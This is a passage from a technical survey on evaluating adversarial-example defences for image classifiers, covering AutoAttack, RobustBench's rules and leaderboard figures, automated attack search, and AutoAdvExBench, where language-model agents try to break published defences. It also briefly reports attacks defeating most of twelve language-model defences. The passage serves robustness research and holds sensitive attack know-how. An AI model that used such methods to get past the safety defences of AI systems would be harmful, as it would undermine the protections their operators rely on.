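Croce and Hein chose the attacks in AutoAttack to fail for different reasons, and fixed all their settings in advance. Two of them use AutoPGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. For each attack, the table gives the number of models (out of 49 deterministic ones) on which it alone left a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The last column gives the largest gap between that attack and the best attack on the same model:

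| Attack | What it adds | Models with accuracy below the reported figure | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | A fast untargeted attack with the usual loss | 21 | 89 points |
| AutoPGD with targeted DLR | Nine target classes and a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits | 45 | Under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | A search for the smallest successful change | 39 | 59 points |
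| Square Attack | Random search that uses scores but no gradients | 17 | 70 points |

The targeted attack needs a small change to the DLR loss. For a target class t, it maximises

( z(t) − z(y) ) / ( z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2 )

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. With the original denominator, z₁ − z₃, the loss would be exactly −1 whenever the true class ranked first and the target third. Its gradient would then be zero, and the attack could not start.

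The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack approximates the boundary between the true class and the target as a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. Square Attack changes the image at random and keeps a change if it helps, for up to 5,000 queries. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on most of the MNIST models. Each gradient attack runs for 100 iterations per target. RobustBench runs the attacks in sequence, running each one only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break, which saves time and produces the combined accuracy automatically.

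One network by Pang and colleagues, who designed the Max-Mahalanobis defence, shows why combining attacks helps. It kept 89.48% accuracy under AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. On k-WTA, a defence whose loss function has many discontinuities, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, lower than any of the gradient attacks did.

AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation.

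For randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients per step, use untargeted losses and leave out FAB because random noise easily undoes the adversarial examples it finds. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version of ME-Net to 26.3%, lower than the 32% under Tramèr and colleagues' hand-built attack. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained version to 18.2%, compared with 15% for the hand-built attack. A standard suite can thus be about as strong as a hand-built attack on a randomised defence, though Lee and Kim's results on diffusion purifiers show that it can also be much weaker.

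Croce and Hein do not claim that AutoAttack is the strongest possible attack. They recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy. It uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that they expect a standard evaluation to measure reliably, which leads to three restrictions:

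- **Zero gradients.** The classifier's gradient with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This rules out defences that round their inputs, such as thermometer encoding. Black-box attacks could replace the gradient attacks but tend to be weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute suited to each defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **Randomness.** The classifier must always give the same output for the same input. EOT is not always enough against random defences, and a classifier whose answer varies needs a different definition of robust accuracy.
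- **Test-time optimisation.** The classifier must not run an optimisation loop for each input, as Defense-GAN does, because evaluators usually need hand-made losses to attack one.

Together these rules exclude most of the non-differentiable, randomised and purification defences in the preceding sections, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard doesn't show that it is weak. Designers of excluded defences have no standard figure to rely on and must build an adaptive attack themselves. Croce and colleagues accept that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard tests appear. They justify the rules by arguing that defences which break them, and lack a mathematical guarantee, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

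The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submission themselves. Anyone can also submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known robust accuracy alongside AutoAttack's result. The warning flag mentioned in the previous section appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The k-WTA model prompted this flag. Its designers had claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and repeating Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack exposed most of the overestimate, but an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence lowered accuracy further, to 0.16%.

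### The leading results

In May 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in the list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench's software, was a large network from 2024. It had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The most robust model at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had 84.97% accuracy under attack. An ordinary network in the ℓ∞ list had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

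Progress under ℓ∞ has been slow. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model has 44.04%, and the leader in 2021 had 66.56%. Croce and colleagues observed in their original paper that the best entries were still variants of adversarial training, improved with extra data and better training schedules. The May 2026 list has no ℓ∞ entry from after 2024.

MeanSparse, the runner-up, adds a step to a trained network that simplifies its internal features. The software's list gives it 73.10%, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives it 75.28% and calls it the most robust model on the same test. Bunzel describes his figures as AutoAttack results, so the most likely explanation is that a later, stronger attack lowered the best known figure. If so, a ranking by AutoAttack alone would wrongly put MeanSparse first.

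Some entries are also open to doubt. The list gives 64.20% for a network that uses SODEF, the differential-equation defence from the section on purification. When Lee and Kim computed gradients directly, they found that SODEF made its classifier less robust. They may have tested a different network, so the two results need not conflict, but the listed network is worth attacking with directly computed gradients too.

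Bunzel's main concern is the accuracy that robust models lose on clean images. The top-ranked robust model is only about one point below the ordinary network in RobustBench's own list, but almost six points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model he found, which reaches 99.50%. The 98 ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 average 12.0 points below that best model and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

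### Searching for adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen re-evaluations that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences and each attack needed careful tuning. Yao and colleagues noticed, however, that these hand-made attacks reused a limited set of techniques, and wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack, to search through combinations of them.

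The program can vary three things:

- the attack, chosen from eight algorithms, with its step sizes, restarts, gradient averaging and other settings;
- the loss, which can be targeted or untargeted, can use logits or probabilities, and includes cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses as well as matching the logits of a clean image;
- the network, from which the program can delete a layer or whose gradient it can replace using BPDA.

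It first changes the network. Using AutoPGD as a trial attack, it tries BPDA at every possible place and then tries removing each layer whose input and output have the same size. It makes adversarial examples on the altered network but always tests them on the original, so it can safely delete a non-differentiable component.

The program then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images that the previous ones failed to break. For each attack, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tests those on 200 images and keeps four, then picks the best of the four on 400 images. A time limit of up to three seconds per image excludes very slow attacks.

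On ten of 24 defended models, the search produced 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14 it found attacks of similar strength that typically took half the time. For three defences, Yao and colleagues also compared the results with attacks that people had designed:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under the automatic search | Accuracy under a hand-made attack |
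|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |
| k-WTA | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

The k-WTA model here is not the copy that RobustBench tested, and Yao and colleagues deliberately excluded from the search the type of attack that had already broken it. Allowing eight attacks in sequence instead of three reduced the first detector's accuracy to 26.87%, below its accuracy under the hand-made attack. For *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the search selected a fairly weak attack, which evaded the detector because it did not make the classifier overconfident.

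The program can also settle some choices about BPDA by trial. Against thermometer encoding, approximating the defence with the identity left 18.5% accuracy, while using a small trained two-layer network left 3.7%. The identity worked better against one JPEG defence, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the trained network. Deleting a component helped most on a model that combined JPEG compression with a function that distorts the output probabilities. AutoAttack, extended with BPDA, left that model with 15.27% accuracy. When the attack omitted the distorting function, accuracy fell to 5.24%, almost the same as for the undefended network.

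The search's results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's on five leading adversarially trained models. This is some evidence that AutoAttack does not greatly overestimate their robustness, although both methods draw on the same known attacks.

These results answer part of Tramèr and colleagues' objection. Much of the work in an adaptive attack is trial and error, which a program can do. But Yao and colleagues built their set of techniques after studying how people had broken defences like these, so the program had an advantage that it would lack against a new kind of defence. They concede that they automate only part of the process and that inventing new kinds of attack still needs experts. The default time limit can also be too short. On one version of k-WTA, accuracy was 63.56% under the normal limit and 17.70% when each attack had 30 seconds per image, so an evaluator who relied on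 the default would have missed most of the vulnerability.

Other programs search for better combinations of attacks without changing the network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) presents one that builds its suite from AutoAttack's components. Yao and colleagues report that an earlier program of this type improved on AutoAttack by at most 1% on adversarially trained models. Neither program handles defences whose gradients need repair.

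### Language models as attackers

A language model that can write code isn't limited to a fixed set of techniques, so it might automate more of the process. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) test whether such models can break published defences without human help. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 46 whose defences they could run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

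For each defence, the attacking model receives the paper, the source code, a working version of the forward computation, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on the unaltered images. This makes scoring simple, but a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because no attack can succeed against a defence that is truly robust on more than half of the images.

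General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages. It first turns the defence into a function from an image to class probabilities, then makes this function differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally runs an iterative attack. Its success depended heavily on the kind of code:

| Language model | Course defences broken | Research defences broken |
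|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research ones. Testing only on teaching examples would not have shown this difference. Both models are much weaker than those of 2026, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

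The four stages show where the attacks failed. Of the 51 research defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned 31 into a working function and made 22 differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack succeeded on 11. The largest drop came at the first stage, so old or complicated code was the most common obstacle. No model in the March 2025 tests broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an older software library, because the models kept calling functions it does not contain.

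When the agent had a working function but no gradient, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable component with no obvious substitute. In one case, the agent wrote its own gradient for such a component, which returned the sum of the input pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right repair. Even giving the model a published attack on the same defence did not help much. In early 2025, the agents struggled with the same step that human evaluators most often omit.

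Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack on the benchmark does not refute the original defence, because the benchmark sometimes uses simplified versions or poor settings. Refuting a published claim requires attacking the version that the paper describes.

### What independent re-evaluation needs

The RobustML website relied on outsiders to submit attacks on published claims and had no baseline attack of its own. Croce and colleagues say that too few people submitted attacks for the site to give an overview of the field. Defences for language models also need outside testing. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had re-evaluated twelve such defences, with attack success above 90% for most.

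Missing or broken code often prevents outside tests. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, even after a few hours' work on each. The usual causes were outdated libraries and missing instructions for installing the software or training the model. They stress that these failures don't mean the papers are wrong. Croce and Hein contacted the developers of many defences, and several did not reply or could supply neither models nor code.

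RobustBench requires a public paper and the trained model, though the model itself can stay private. It can list a result without the model for a time, marked as unverified. For a claim that anyone can check, authors should release more:

- **The trained weights.** A critic who has to retrain the network may end up attacking a different one, and the two sides can then disagree without either being wrong, as Fort and Zhang's group partly did.
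- **The complete defence.** This includes preprocessing, detector thresholds and the exact versions of the software libraries, along with the one-line script mentioned earlier.
- **The attack.** Its code should come with every setting and any substitute gradients. Readers can then look for the faults that the binarization test and similar checks reveal.
- **The finished adversarial examples, with the original images.** Anyone can then measure whether each change stays within the budget and whether the system still gets the image wrong, without running the attack again.
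- **The result for every image under every attack.** For a randomised defence, this should include the number of scoring draws and how often each one gave the right answer.

Attackers should publish the same material. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a companion website to AutoAdvExBench, provides the agents' logs for each defence and language model, including failed attempts. Attackers publish per-image results less often, although these take up almost no space. A later evaluator who has them can run one new attack and compute the combined accuracy without repeating the earlier attacks.
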